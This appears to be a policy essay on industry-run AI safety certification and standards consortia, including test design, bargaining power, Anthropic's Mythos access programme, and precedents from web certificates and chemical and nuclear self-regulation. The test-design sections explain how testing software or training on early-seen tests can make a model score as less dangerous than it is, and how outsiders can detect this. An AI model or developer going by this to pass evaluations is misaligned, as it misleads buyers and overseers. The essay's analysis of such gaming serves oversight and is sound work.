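Commercial interests may delay a standard instead of weakening its text. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe studied the years 1993 to 2003 at the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its standards took longer to finish as the internet became more commercial. Simcoe compared them with IETF documents that did not become standards, where companies had less to fight over, and linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain.

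He studied standards that let products work together, which companies usually want in some form. A company may prefer no safety criterion at all, so it could benefit even more from delay. But a fast decision is not reassuring on its own. Three founders could settle the number of attempts in an afternoon because they all want the same number, while twelve companies with different interests may argue over it for a year.

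### Money, tests and computing power

A member that provides much of the budget can decide what gets done first. Suppose a consortium needs $10 million a year and one founder gives $4 million, on condition that it goes to biological tests. The consortium will probably produce good biological tests and delay its cyberattack criteria. Published accounts would show the $4 million but might not show the condition. The Forum's three-year funding commitment should reduce one form of pressure, because members cannot easily withdraw their money after a decision they dislike.

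Nguyen and colleagues propose keeping industry money out of the process that defines "safe", which would deal with this more directly. It would also be expensive and would need funding every year.

Technically strong members have their best opportunity to shape the criteria in designing the tests. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score is the good result, so a founder gains if the testing software brings out less of what its model can do.

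Suppose the standard software gives a founder's model tools it uses poorly, and its chance of breaking into a practice network falls from 4 per cent per attempt to 0.5 per cent. With ten attempts at each of fifty networks, it breaks into about two and passes. Larkfield's model works well with the same tools, so it keeps its 4 per cent chance, breaks into about seventeen and fails. The founder's model is still as dangerous as Larkfield's when an attacker gives it better tools.

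An outsider who saw only the scores would conclude that the founder had built a safer model. To spot the problem, the outsider would need the test software, access to both models, and the skill to try other tools. The disclosures that OpenAI recommends for frontier assessments would help a great deal if the criteria required them.

Control over computing power can have the same effect without any change to the wording of the criteria. If each attempt costs $500, one attempt on each of fifty networks costs $25,000, and ten attempts on each cost $250,000. An assessor that relied on a founder for free computing could run only as many attempts as the founder paid for. The assessor's report should therefore state how many attempts the assessor ran and who supplied the computers.

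### Approving assessors and revising the tests

A dominant member that controls assessor approval can favour firms that share its view of a good test without openly rejecting anyone. An experience requirement like the one in the Larkfield example would be enough to do this, and the published list of approved firms would still look respectable. An outsider would learn more from a list of the firms that applied and failed, with the reasons.

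Assessors also have a financial interest in the criteria. Nemko helps clients prepare for audits and supports the assessment process, and it expects Appia's specifications to strengthen every part of that business. Its experience will probably make the criteria easier to apply, but it also has a reason to prefer criteria that require a lot of assessment, while a developer may want less.

The White House Accord lets companies pick their own auditor, which needs no government licence, as the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* explains with approval. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the accord does not set detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test.

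CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. A company could therefore hire its auditor before it had finished writing the standards the auditor would use.

Whoever controls revisions can undo any earlier decision. Under the host's template, the steering committee can even adopt a new version of the charter, which takes effect 30 days after approval. Because the tests change every quarter, seeing them early is also an advantage. If the founders help write the next set and see it eight weeks before Larkfield does, they have eight extra weeks to train their models for it.

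Outsiders can detect this fairly well by building a second set of fifty practice networks, similar to the official set, and testing the same models on both. If a model breaks into two of the official networks but fifteen of the new ones, it has probably learned the official test.

### Limits on dominance

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards developers, has long had a benchmark for committee balance. No interest category should make up more than one-third of a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority of any other committee. The usual categories are producers, users and people with a general interest.

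On a twelve-member committee with one vote each, the one-third safety limit would allow four developers. If they voted together under a majority rule, they would have 4/9 of the power, compared with 6/7 for the bloc that had half the votes. This large improvement depends on the voting rule. If eight votes were needed, the eight other members could pass a demanding test over the developers' objections. A three-quarters rule would require nine votes, so a consortium that kept one would give its developers a veto even if it adopted the one-third limit.

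Among Appia's founding members, the six industrial users exceed the limit at 46 per cent, while the four model, platform and compute providers are just inside it at 31 per cent. The Forum would far exceed the limit, since all its members develop or deploy frontier models, but it does not claim to be a balanced standards committee.

The categories are the weak point because a company that builds its products on Google's models counts as a user but may be reluctant to vote against Google. If two such users joined the four developers on the twelve-member committee, the bloc would again have six votes and 6/7 of the power under a majority rule. A stricter version would classify members by where their money comes from and count a consultant with its largest client. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, goes further by dividing its members into chambers with equal voting weight,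 though this also depends on putting each member in the right chamber.

ANSI's procedural rules may protect outsiders better than its numerical ones. An accredited standards developer must consider objections, explain in writing how it dealt with them, and offer a way to appeal. But it has to test for dominance only if someone affected by the standard complains in writing, so a small company has to notice the problem and be willing to accuse its biggest supplier. The host's template for projects like Appia also allows appeals, but the chair and the steering committee hear them, so the people who made a decision also review it.

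None of these limits would reveal a test that happened to favor one company's model. To detect one, a consortium needs people who can rerun the test and have no stake in the result. If the Authority could have only one safeguard, I would choose this one over another seat on the board, because a seat is of little use to someone who can't check what the founders' engineers tell them.

### Proving that dominance changed a criterion

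Suppose a published draft requires ten attempts per network and the final version requires one. Larkfield suspects the founders, but they may have had a good reason. Perhaps repeated attempts gave the same result as single ones, and the other nine were a waste of money. To tell the difference, Larkfield would need:

- every dated version of the criterion, with the employer of whoever proposed each change;
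- the evidence for the change, and the written replies to anyone who objected;
- attendance and votes by company, including proposals that a committee stopped before a vote;
- the source of the money and computing power behind the tests;
- the results for each founder's models under both versions.

The last item is the most revealing and the hardest to get. If the founders' models passed under both versions, the founders gained little from the change beyond a cheaper test. If the models failed with ten attempts and passed with one, and independent testers had objected, the case against the founders would be strong, and stronger still if only the founders had supplied evidence for the change.

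A single suspicious change can be a coincidence, so Larkfield should also look at changes that hurt the founders. Suppose the founders proposed twenty changes that affected whether their own models passed. Self-interest would be a good explanation if nineteen made passing easier, but a poor one if ten made it harder. Larkfield would learn much less from how often the founders' proposals were adopted, because companies with more expertise may make better proposals.

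Whether these records are available depends largely on a choice founders make at the start. Under the host's template, what happens in meetings is not confidential, but members need approval from the steering committee or the working group to disclose it publicly. The template also offers a mode in which members draft in a software repository, which records every change, its date and the account that made it. If the repository is public, Larkfield could find out who replaced ten with one without asking anyone's permission.

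## How membership and certification conditions change bargaining power

Records like these could help Larkfield show that the founders changed a criterion to suit themselves, but Larkfield might have to accept the criterion anyway. If its customers insist on the consortium's certificate, it can't leave without losing their business, while a founder whose customers already trust it probably can.

### What a certificate is worth

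A party's outside option is what it gets by walking away from a deal. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two bargainers would divide a deal's value. In its simplest form, each side gets its outside option plus half of the value left after subtracting both outside options. If the deal is worth V, the developer's outside option is d and the buyer's is b, the developer gets d + (V − d − b)/2.

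Suppose a bank wants to use Larkfield's model, and the deal is worth 100 to them jointly. Without the deal, the bank could get 40 elsewhere and Larkfield could get 20. The deal therefore creates a gain of 40 over what they could get separately. Each takes half of that gain, so Larkfield ends up with 40 and the bank with 60.

Without a certificate, the deal might be worth only 70, because the bank would have to run its own tests and pay more for insurance. The gain is then 10, and Larkfield gets 25. It would pay up to 15 for the certificate.

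Suppose other buyers start to demand certificates too. If Larkfield doesn't have one, its outside option falls from 20 to 5, and it gets only 17.5 from the bank. It would now pay up to 22.5 for the certificate, although neither its model nor the tests have changed.

| Larkfield's position | Value of the deal | Bank's outside option | Larkfield's outside option | Larkfield gets | Bank gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
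| Certified | 100 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Uncertified | 70 | 40 | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Uncertified, and other buyers require a certificate | 70 | 40 | 5 | 17.5 | 52.5 |

A certifier can therefore charge more as its certificate spreads, even if its tests don't improve. The bank also benefits from the other buyers' demands if it is willing to deal with an uncertified developer. Its share of the deal with Larkfield rises from 45 to 52.5 because Larkfield has no better alternative.

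Much of the cost of certification doesn't depend on how many customers a developer has. If the certificate costs 12 and Larkfield has one deal, it keeps 28 of the 40 it gets from that deal, only 3 more than it would get uncertified. A developer with fifty such deals pays 0.24 per deal and keeps 39.76 from each.

Suppose a certificate costs 20 and would add 30 to the value of a deal between Larkfield, a small developer, and a bank. The bank gets half of that gain, so Larkfield would pay 20 to receive 15 and won't buy the certificate for this deal alone. If the bank paid 10 of the fee, each side would come out 5 ahead. Without such a contribution, a small developer may go without a certificate that is worth more than it costs.

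### Raising rivals' costs

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a dominant firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it raises competitors' costs more. The firm only needs the price it can charge to rise by more than its own cost per sale. It does not have to bankrupt anyone or sell at a loss, as it might in a price war.

In US coal mining, for example, small operators alleged that the largest companies had agreed with the miners' union on a high wage for the whole industry. The large mines were more mechanised and used less labour for each ton of coal, so the same wage raised their cost per ton less.

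Certification could work the same way. Suppose the bank's outside option of 40 depends on buying from a small developer, and that developer stops selling to banks because it can't afford the certificate. The bank's outside option falls to 30. A founder with an outside option of 20 now gets 45 from the bank instead of 40. Over fifty such deals the founder earns an extra 250, so it would still come out well ahead if certification cost 120, ten times what Larkfield paid.

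The banks lose the same 250, because each deal is still worth 100 and the founder takes more of it. The certificate may still be worth the cost if the small developer's model, which it keeps off the market, would have helped attackers break into hospitals. Either way, outsiders can infer little about a founder's motives from its willingness to accept an expensive requirement.

### Why a weaker developer may want a stricter certifier

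Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006) gives a reason to expect small companies to want demanding tests. It analyses how the owner of a technology chooses an organisation to endorse it. An owner with a strong product can pick a friendly organisation, but one with a weaker product needs a more credible endorsement, so it makes more concessions to users and chooses an organisation that is harder to please.

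Suppose half of all new models are safe, and developers can't tell in advance whether theirs is. A lenient certifier passes every safe model and half the unsafe ones. A strict certifier passes every safe model and a tenth of the unsafe ones. A model with a lenient certificate therefore has a 67 per cent chance of being safe, and one with a strict certificate has a 91 per cent chance.

A bank might buy a model from Google if it is 60 per cent sure the model is safe, because Google has a long record and can pay for any damage. It might want to be 80 per cent sure before buying from Larkfield. Google would choose the lenient certifier, where it has a 75 per cent chance of passing, compared with 55 per cent at the strict one. Larkfield would also be more likely to pass at the lenient certifier, but that certificate wouldn't make the bank sure enough to buy from it.

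Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2007) later compared the rules of many standards bodies and found that bodies friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions from those owners, as the theory predicts. The concessions concerned matters such as patent licences, so this is only indirect evidence about safety tests.

The theory also assumes that developers can choose which certificate to buy. If cloud providers accepted only the Authority's certificate and the bank didn't find it convincing, Larkfield would have to buy two certificates at 12 each. The total of 24 is more than either certificate could be worth to a company with one customer. A safety-conscious start-up could therefore object to a compulsory certificate because it was too lenient.

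### Who can leave and who can refuse

The same questions apply to everyone in the chain: what they can fall back on, and whom they can shut out.

| Party | What it can fall back on | Whom it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Founding developer | Its reputation, or a new consortium | New members, and assessors it considers unqualified |
| Small developer | Buyers that don't require a certificate | Few parties that matter to the others |
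| Cloud provider | Hosting other models | Developers that need its computers |
| Large buyer | Other certified suppliers | Uncertified developers |
| Insurer | Other kinds of business | Uninsurable developers and their customers |
| Assessor | Other audit work | Clients, at the cost of their fees |
| Government | Its own testers and legal powers | Any model, if the law allows |

Before the certificate is established, a founder has the most to gain from threatening to leave. If Google left the Authority today, banks could not use the certificate to compare Google's models with those of its main rivals, and the companies would be further from the industry consensus the White House requested. Once most buyers required the certificate, Google would also lose sales by leaving. Larkfield would also benefit from bargaining early, before its outside option falls from 20 to 5, but it is not part of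 the negotiations.

Cloud providers may have the most power over a small developer. If a bank refuses Larkfield, it can look for another, but few companies rent out enough chips to run a frontier model for many customers. Some of those companies also have a financial interest in which developers succeed. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in the newsletter AI Central, says Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI. If Microsoft refused to host uncertified models, it might prevent attacks from its data centres, but it would also protect its investment.

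A single insurer has less power, because a developer it turns away can buy cover from a competitor. Its refusal matters most when other insurers fear the same claims. Assessors can be powerful simply because there are too few of them. If only three are accredited and all are busy for months, Larkfield has to accept their terms or wait.

Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* points out that developers recover a significant fraction of a frontier model's training cost in its first few months on sale, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. This can put a developer under more time pressure than its certifier, whereas Nash's equal split assumes the pressure is the same on both sides. If Larkfield expected to earn $5 million a week for twenty weeks and very little afterwards, a six-week queue would cost it $30 million. A certifier could extract a large concession just by being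 slow, even if it eventually approved every applicant.

A large developer may lose more money than Larkfield in the same queue, but it has other products to sell while it waits, whereas a start-up could run out of cash.

A government can refuse a developer entry to its whole market, and the developer can't get permission to sell there from a rival government. But the government's bargaining power depends on the market's size. OpenAI might delay a launch in a small country that imposed an expensive test, but it would find it much harder to give up the United States.

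### Access to Mythos through Project Glasswing

Anthropic has already made access to a model a benefit of membership. On 7 April 2026, it launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software. Anthropic did not plan a general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

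Glasswing raises the same bargaining problem, although it doesn't certify AI models. Anthropic sets the conditions, and an organisation that doesn't meet them goes without a tool its competitors may have.

Admission was probably a bigger barrier than price. After the credits ran out, members would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. A scan that read 200 million tokens and wrote 20 million would cost $7,500. A small security company could afford that, but it couldn't buy access unless Anthropic admitted it.

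In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, all of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company acknowledged in its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

The project had no members in India at first. The industry association Nasscom reportedly wrote to Anthropic to argue that Indian companies maintain code used around the world, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 cybersecurity* (2026). The June expansion included India, though Anthropic did not name the recipients there. In November, the Jaipur software company Data Ingenious advertised its access to a later version, Mythos 5.2, much as a company might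 advertise a certificate. Its chief executive said the model's security was "now delivered to our customers", although the company had not said what it had run with the model so far.

Anthropic's approval did not guarantee that members would keep their access. The June export-control order suspended access for foreign nationals. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. The export rule determined who kept access, regardless of how well they had used the preview. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved, according to a notice on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

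On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access. Defense Access is for protecting an organisation's own systems, and Red Team Access also allows authorised practice attacks. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and has the fewest restrictions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test of how much the first two levels matter. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten simulated cyber operations:

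| Access | Attempts completed, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Defense | 4 |
| Red Team | 34 |

The model was the same throughout, and the difference came from what Anthropic's filters allowed. The level of access could easily decide whether a company that sells practice attacks wins a contract. A new applicant may wait a few weeks for Red Team Access and use Defense Access in the meantime. Existing Glasswing members moved straight to Specialized Access and needed no new approval for the models they already used. Individual researchers can't apply for Red Team Access.

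These conditions serve a safety purpose, because a model that completes 34 of 50 cyber operations could do a lot of damage if misused. Glasswing partners have also used their access well, finding at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* notes that the data come from a survey of a limited number of partners and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

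The figures come from Anthropic. They show that members benefited, but they don't show that the excluded organisations would have misused the model. Some of the benefits reached outsiders. For example, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, and the repair protects anyone who installs it. Members could use the preview only to find and fix vulnerabilities, according to an analysis by the competition-policy site ProMarket. This restriction should have limited their commercial advantage.

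Anthropic's power over applicants may not last. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. If one of them offers a similar model on easier terms, a company that Anthropic refuses will have a much better alternative, and Anthropic's security requirements will provide less protection.

In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this kind of work. In October, Anthropic still decided who was admitted, although it worked with the US government to vet applicants for Specialized Access.

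### Altman's forum

Sam Altman would put conditions on access to AI on a much larger scale. In the Financial Times on 1 July 2026, he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the members would include government representatives and independent technical experts.

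Axios describes the plan as using access to frontier models and markets as "leverage" for compliance. OpenAI's Chris Lehane made a similar connection after the G7 summit in June, saying he hoped the standards would be a pathway to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*.

Refusing access to models and refusing access to markets put pressure on different parties. A country with no frontier developer of its own has most to fear from losing access to models. Larkfield already has a model, so it would worry more about losing customers in the countries that joined.

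Suppose joining the forum gives a country access to the best models, which are worth 100 to it, but following the forum's rules takes away 30 of that value. Membership is then worth 70, so the country joins if a freely available open-weight model is worth 60. If the open-weight model improves to 75, the country stays out. The forum's power over countries depends partly on keeping its members' models well ahead of the alternatives, which gives it an awkward reason to disfavor good open-weight models.

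The promise of access also has to be believable. If the country thought there was a one-in-three chance that Washington would cut it off even if it joined, leaving it with the open-weight model, joining would be worth only about 57 after subtracting the burden of the rules, less than the 60 it would get by staying out. Governments that saw ENISA lose access to Mythos have good reason to consider this risk.

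Carrying out the threat to withhold models would be expensive. Hyperdimensional argues that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI services to almost the whole world. If OpenAI alone refused to supply a large country, Google could take the business. A joint refusal would be much stronger, but an agreement among rivals not to supply a customer would raise a competition-law problem.

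The forum would probably work better if governments enforced its rules. Brookings cites the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. An international committee wrote them, but national banking regulators enforced them, so a bank could not opt out. Governments could adopt the forum's rules in the same way, without making the developers decide which countries to punish.

### Apple and the certificate issuers

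In web security, a gatekeeper overrode its consortium. A secure website gives a visitor's browser a digital certificate showing that the site controls its web address. Companies called issuers provide these certificates, and browser makers decide which issuers to trust. If a browser rejects a certificate, the visitor sees a warning or can't connect.

Issuers and browser makers write common rules in a voluntary consortium called the CA/Browser Forum. A new rule needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and a majority of those cast by browser makers, so in theory neither side can impose a rule on the other.

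For years they disagreed about how long a certificate should last. When a web address changes hands, the previous owner may still be able to impersonate the site until the old certificate expires. A shorter life limits this risk, but website owners must renew more often.

In February 2017, issuers rejected a proposal to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from about three years to one. Security researcher Helme's *Ballot SC22 Reduce Certificate Lifetimes* reports that 24 issuers voted against it and only one, the free service Let's Encrypt, voted for it. The next month, the two sides compromised on 825 days, about 27 months, in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017).

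Google tried again in 2019, with support from Apple and Let's Encrypt. Its proposal, CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), pointed out that an issuer could check a website's details and reuse that check up to 825 days later to issue a certificate valid for another 825 days, so a mistake could last about four and a half years. The proposal would have cut this to a little over two years.

Entrust Datacard, an issuer, replied that nobody had produced a comprehensive security analysis showing that the change was worthwhile. Bailey (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, gave the company's reasons and cited surveys of website owners by three Forum members. In the survey by DigiCert, another issuer, 81 per cent of respondents opposed the change and 70 per cent had no automatic way to replace certificates. Sleevi (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, quoted an email with the opposite conclusion, that many companies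 were managing their certificates badly and needed to modernise.

The issuers voted the proposal down:

| Ballot | Proposal | Issuers: yes, no, abstain | Browsers and other users of certificates: yes, no, abstain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Cut the maximum from 825 days to about a year | 11, 20, 2 | 7, 0, 0 | Failed |
| July 2020 | Write the browser makers' own requirements into the standard | 15, 4, 1 | 5, 0, 1 | Passed |
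| April 2025 | Cut the maximum from 398 days to 47 by March 2029 | 25, 0, 5 | 4, 0, 0 | Passed |

The 2019 proposal needed yes votes from two-thirds of the issuers voting yes or no, which meant 21 of 31, but it got 11. The official notice records that it failed, though a later line mistakenly states that it met the two-thirds requirement.

Five months later, Apple announced that its Safari browser would reject any new certificate valid for more than 398 days, starting on 1 September 2020. It told the Forum at a meeting and did not ask for a vote. According to Entrust's *Apple announces 398 day maximum certificate lifetime* (2020), Apple might also stop trusting the issuer's root certificate, on which all the issuer's other certificates depend.

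Issuers had blocked the rule in the Forum, but by May 2020 one of them was asking Apple to explain it. In *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, Santoni (2020) told Apple he understood that it would treat longer certificates as a violation of its policy for issuers. He asked the company to publish this, because nobody could infer it from the public notice.

Safari had only about 18 per cent of the browser market, but Helme considered that easily enough for Apple to cap certificate lifetimes alone (*Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020*). An issuer that ignored the cap would have sold certificates that failed for nearly one visitor in five. Its customers could have switched to another issuer, and losing one supplier would hardly have affected Apple. If all the issuers had refused together, Safari would have shown errors across much of the web and Apple might have backed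 down. But the issuers were competitors, and each could expect to lose customers to the others if it refused.

Google and Mozilla prepared to enforce the same limit in Chrome and Firefox, according to TechBeacon's *Google, Apple, Mozilla enforce 1-year max certificate expiration*. In July 2020, the CA/Browser Forum passed *Ballot SC031*, which added the browser makers' separate requirements to the common standard. Seven issuers that had voted no in 2019 now voted yes, and the four that voted no had all done so in 2019 too.

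The issuers may have voted yes without changing their minds, since voting no would have left the written standard out of step with rules the browsers were going to enforce anyway. One issuer, HARICA, voted yes but called the 398-day limit controversial and the ballot "overloaded", according to a message reproduced in CA/Browser Forum's *VOTING BEGINS* (2020).

By 2025, opposition to shorter certificate lifetimes had largely disappeared. Apple, supported by Google, Mozilla and the issuer Sectigo, proposed gradually reducing the maximum lifetime to 47 days. Apple argued that details in certificates become less reliable with age, and that systems for cancelling bad certificates early often fail. No issuer voted against the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), and at least six of the issuers that voted for it had opposed a limit of about a year in 2019.

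A certificate that lasts 47 days needs replacing about eight times a year, so most website owners will need to automate the work. This creates business for some issuers. Sectigo's *CA/Browser Forum passes ballot to reduce SSL/TLS certificates to 47 day maximum* promotes the company's own automation products as a way to prepare. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* reports that the Taiwanese issuer TWCA abstained from the vote because it feared that websites that failed to automate might abandon encrypted connections.

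Apple probably used its power to make the web safer. The limit applied to every issuer, and any browser could check a certificate's dates automatically. Let's Encrypt offered free certificates and free renewal tools, so a website owner could comply without paying an issuer. SSL.com says in *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020* that the further cut to 198 days in March 2026 did not affect its customers' annual billing, although this does not count the time customers' staff spent adapting. The ballots do not measure how many attacks the shorter limits have prevented, so Entrust Datacard's demand for better evidence was reasonable.

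A cloud provider could do to an AI consortium what Apple did to the issuers. If the consortium settled on one attempt per practice network, Microsoft could announce that it would host only models that pass with ten attempts. It could also accept only the Authority's certificate, even if another were stricter.

The AI case is more worrying for two reasons. A safety score is harder to check than a certificate's expiry date because it depends on the attempts, tools and filters used in the test. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would also gain customers if a rival developer failed certification, whereas Apple gained little if a certificate issuer lost business.

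### Telling safety from exclusion

A gatekeeper makes people safer when it refuses models that are more dangerous than the ones it admits, or when developers fix their models to get in. It excludes developers without making people safer when the refused models are just as safe as the admitted ones and their developers can't do anything useful to qualify. Most real gatekeepers will do some of both, and finding out how much of each requires data.

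Prices could rise whether certification reassures buyers or removes competitors, so the effect on buyers is more revealing. In the bargaining example, a useful certificate raised Larkfield's share from 25 to 40 and the bank's from 45 to 60. Excluding a rival raised the founder's share from 40 to 45 but cut the bank's from 60 to 55. Buyers should therefore buy more at the higher price if certification mainly reassures them, and buy less or complain about having fewer suppliers if it mainly removes competitors.

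| Data | Pattern that suggests more safety | Pattern that suggests mere exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and sales | Certified developers charge more and sell more | Founders charge more while total sales fall |
| Entry | New developers keep qualifying | Few new developers qualify after the rule begins |
| Refusals | Refused models do worse on independent tests | Refused and approved models do equally well |
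| Second attempts | Developers fix a dangerous flaw and pass | Developers fail again over fees, paperwork or staffing |
| Waiting times | Riskier models take longer | Founders' rivals take longer at the same level of risk |

A certifier's refusals are the most useful evidence of whether it is doing its job. Suppose it approves thirty models and refuses ten, and independent testers then try all forty on new practice networks. If the approved models break into two networks on average and the refused ones into seventeen, the certifier is doing its job. If both groups average two, the certifier needs another explanation for the ten refusals.

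Even this comparison misses developers that never apply. If Larkfield knows it can't pay the fee, it won't appear among the refusals, and the certifier's record may look faultless. Researchers would need to count developers before and after the rule and ask those that left the market why. They would also need to compare the results with those from a country or industry without such a rule, because many start-ups fail for reasons unrelated to certification.

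For each application, a certifier could publish the developer's size but not its name, along with the fee, the waiting time and the reason for the decision. Anthropic could do the same for its cyber programme, and add how many applicants from each country it turned down at each level of access. A company like Data Ingenious could then see whether its competitors faced the same conditions.

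## Whether industry-run certification becomes lax

If a certifier published its refusals, outsiders could also see whether it ever refused a major company. Critics of the Standards Authority suspect it would never do so, because the companies it checks would be paying for it. Industry funding alone doesn't prove them right, since brokers pay for FINRA and it still expels some of them.

A certifier can be lenient in its criteria or in its checking. It could let Larkfield pass after one attempt per practice network, or it could demand ten attempts and then accept a report with invented results. Older industries have had both problems, and economists have measured the consequences in a few cases.

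### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, launched the Responsible Care program in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most of the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so the worst company's record hurt all of them.

The association made the programme a condition of membership. Chemical executives sat on its board and its members funded it. King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no pollution limits. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but could do so by using less office paper.

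Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any when King and Lenox published their study in 2000.

US factories report their toxic emissions to the government, so King and Lenox did not have to rely on the self-assessments. They followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996 and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a facility of its size in the same line of business.

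Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, and in the main analysis members improved more slowly than non-members. Another analysis that controlled for fixed differences between companies found no significant effect. The study is fairly good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' progress, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down. Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that the programme had not caused.

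Companies choose whether to join, which makes it difficult to compare members with outsiders. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) partly addressed this by using the fact that a company joins with all its plants. If local pressure on a plant in New Jersey persuaded Dow Chemical to join, for example, Dow's plant in Louisiana would join too, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme gives a better estimate of membership's effect, provided that improvements in New Jersey don't spread to Louisiana.

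Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. An earlier draft of their paper found increases of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution intensity, and only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither the draft nor the later paper found that the average member became cleaner.

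King and Lenox suggest how a safety programme could make its members perform worse. Membership makes companies look alike, so a heavy polluter can point to it when neighbours or regulators complain. Once the pressure eases, the company has less reason to spend money on cleaning up. If every member of the Standards Authority got the same certificate, the developer with the weakest safeguards would likewise gain the most from it.

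Responsible Care's early record on accidents looks better. Members had an estimated 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants each year from 1988 to 2001, depending on the method. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) suggests that facilities follow safety rules out of self-interest. An explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. An AI developer may similarly work harder to stop thieves from copying its model than to stop customers from misusing it.

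### Outside certifiers with little effect

In 1996 the chemical association introduced reviews by industry peers to make its checks more credible, but these reviews did not audit companies or identify violations of regulations. Li and colleagues describe how a campaign group tested the programme in 1992 by calling 192 member facilities with nine questions about policies they had promised to make public. Only about 19 answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, after the peer reviews had begun, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

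From 2005, the association required members to obtain independent certification and renew it every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after this change. It found no discernible effect on emissions across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. An early version of the paper reported a reduction, and some older papers cite that result.

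*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 facilities.

A likely explanation is that the certifiers checked management systems, which a company can run properly while emitting as much as before. Government regulation had also caught up with many of the programme's requirements by 2002, so certification added less. Neither explanation requires a corrupt auditor, so a certifier can do its job properly and still make no difference if the criteria are weak.

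### The nuclear operators' institute

US nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Like the chemical companies, they wrote their own standards and paid for their own programme. But INPO inspects the plants, usually about every two years, with teams that include experienced staff from other operators, who may notice bad maintenance habits.

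INPO gives each plant a score. It keeps the scores from the public but has shared them with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run utility has had to face colleagues who knew about it. The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and has taken the scores into account when setting premiums, so a poor score can also cost a utility money. Since the operators own the insurer, they share the cost when one of them has an accident.

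INPO cannot close a reactor, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the NRC's power to shut plants down matters. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without lasting improvement. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure worked much better once the plant was losing money every day. INPO told the utility's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives left.

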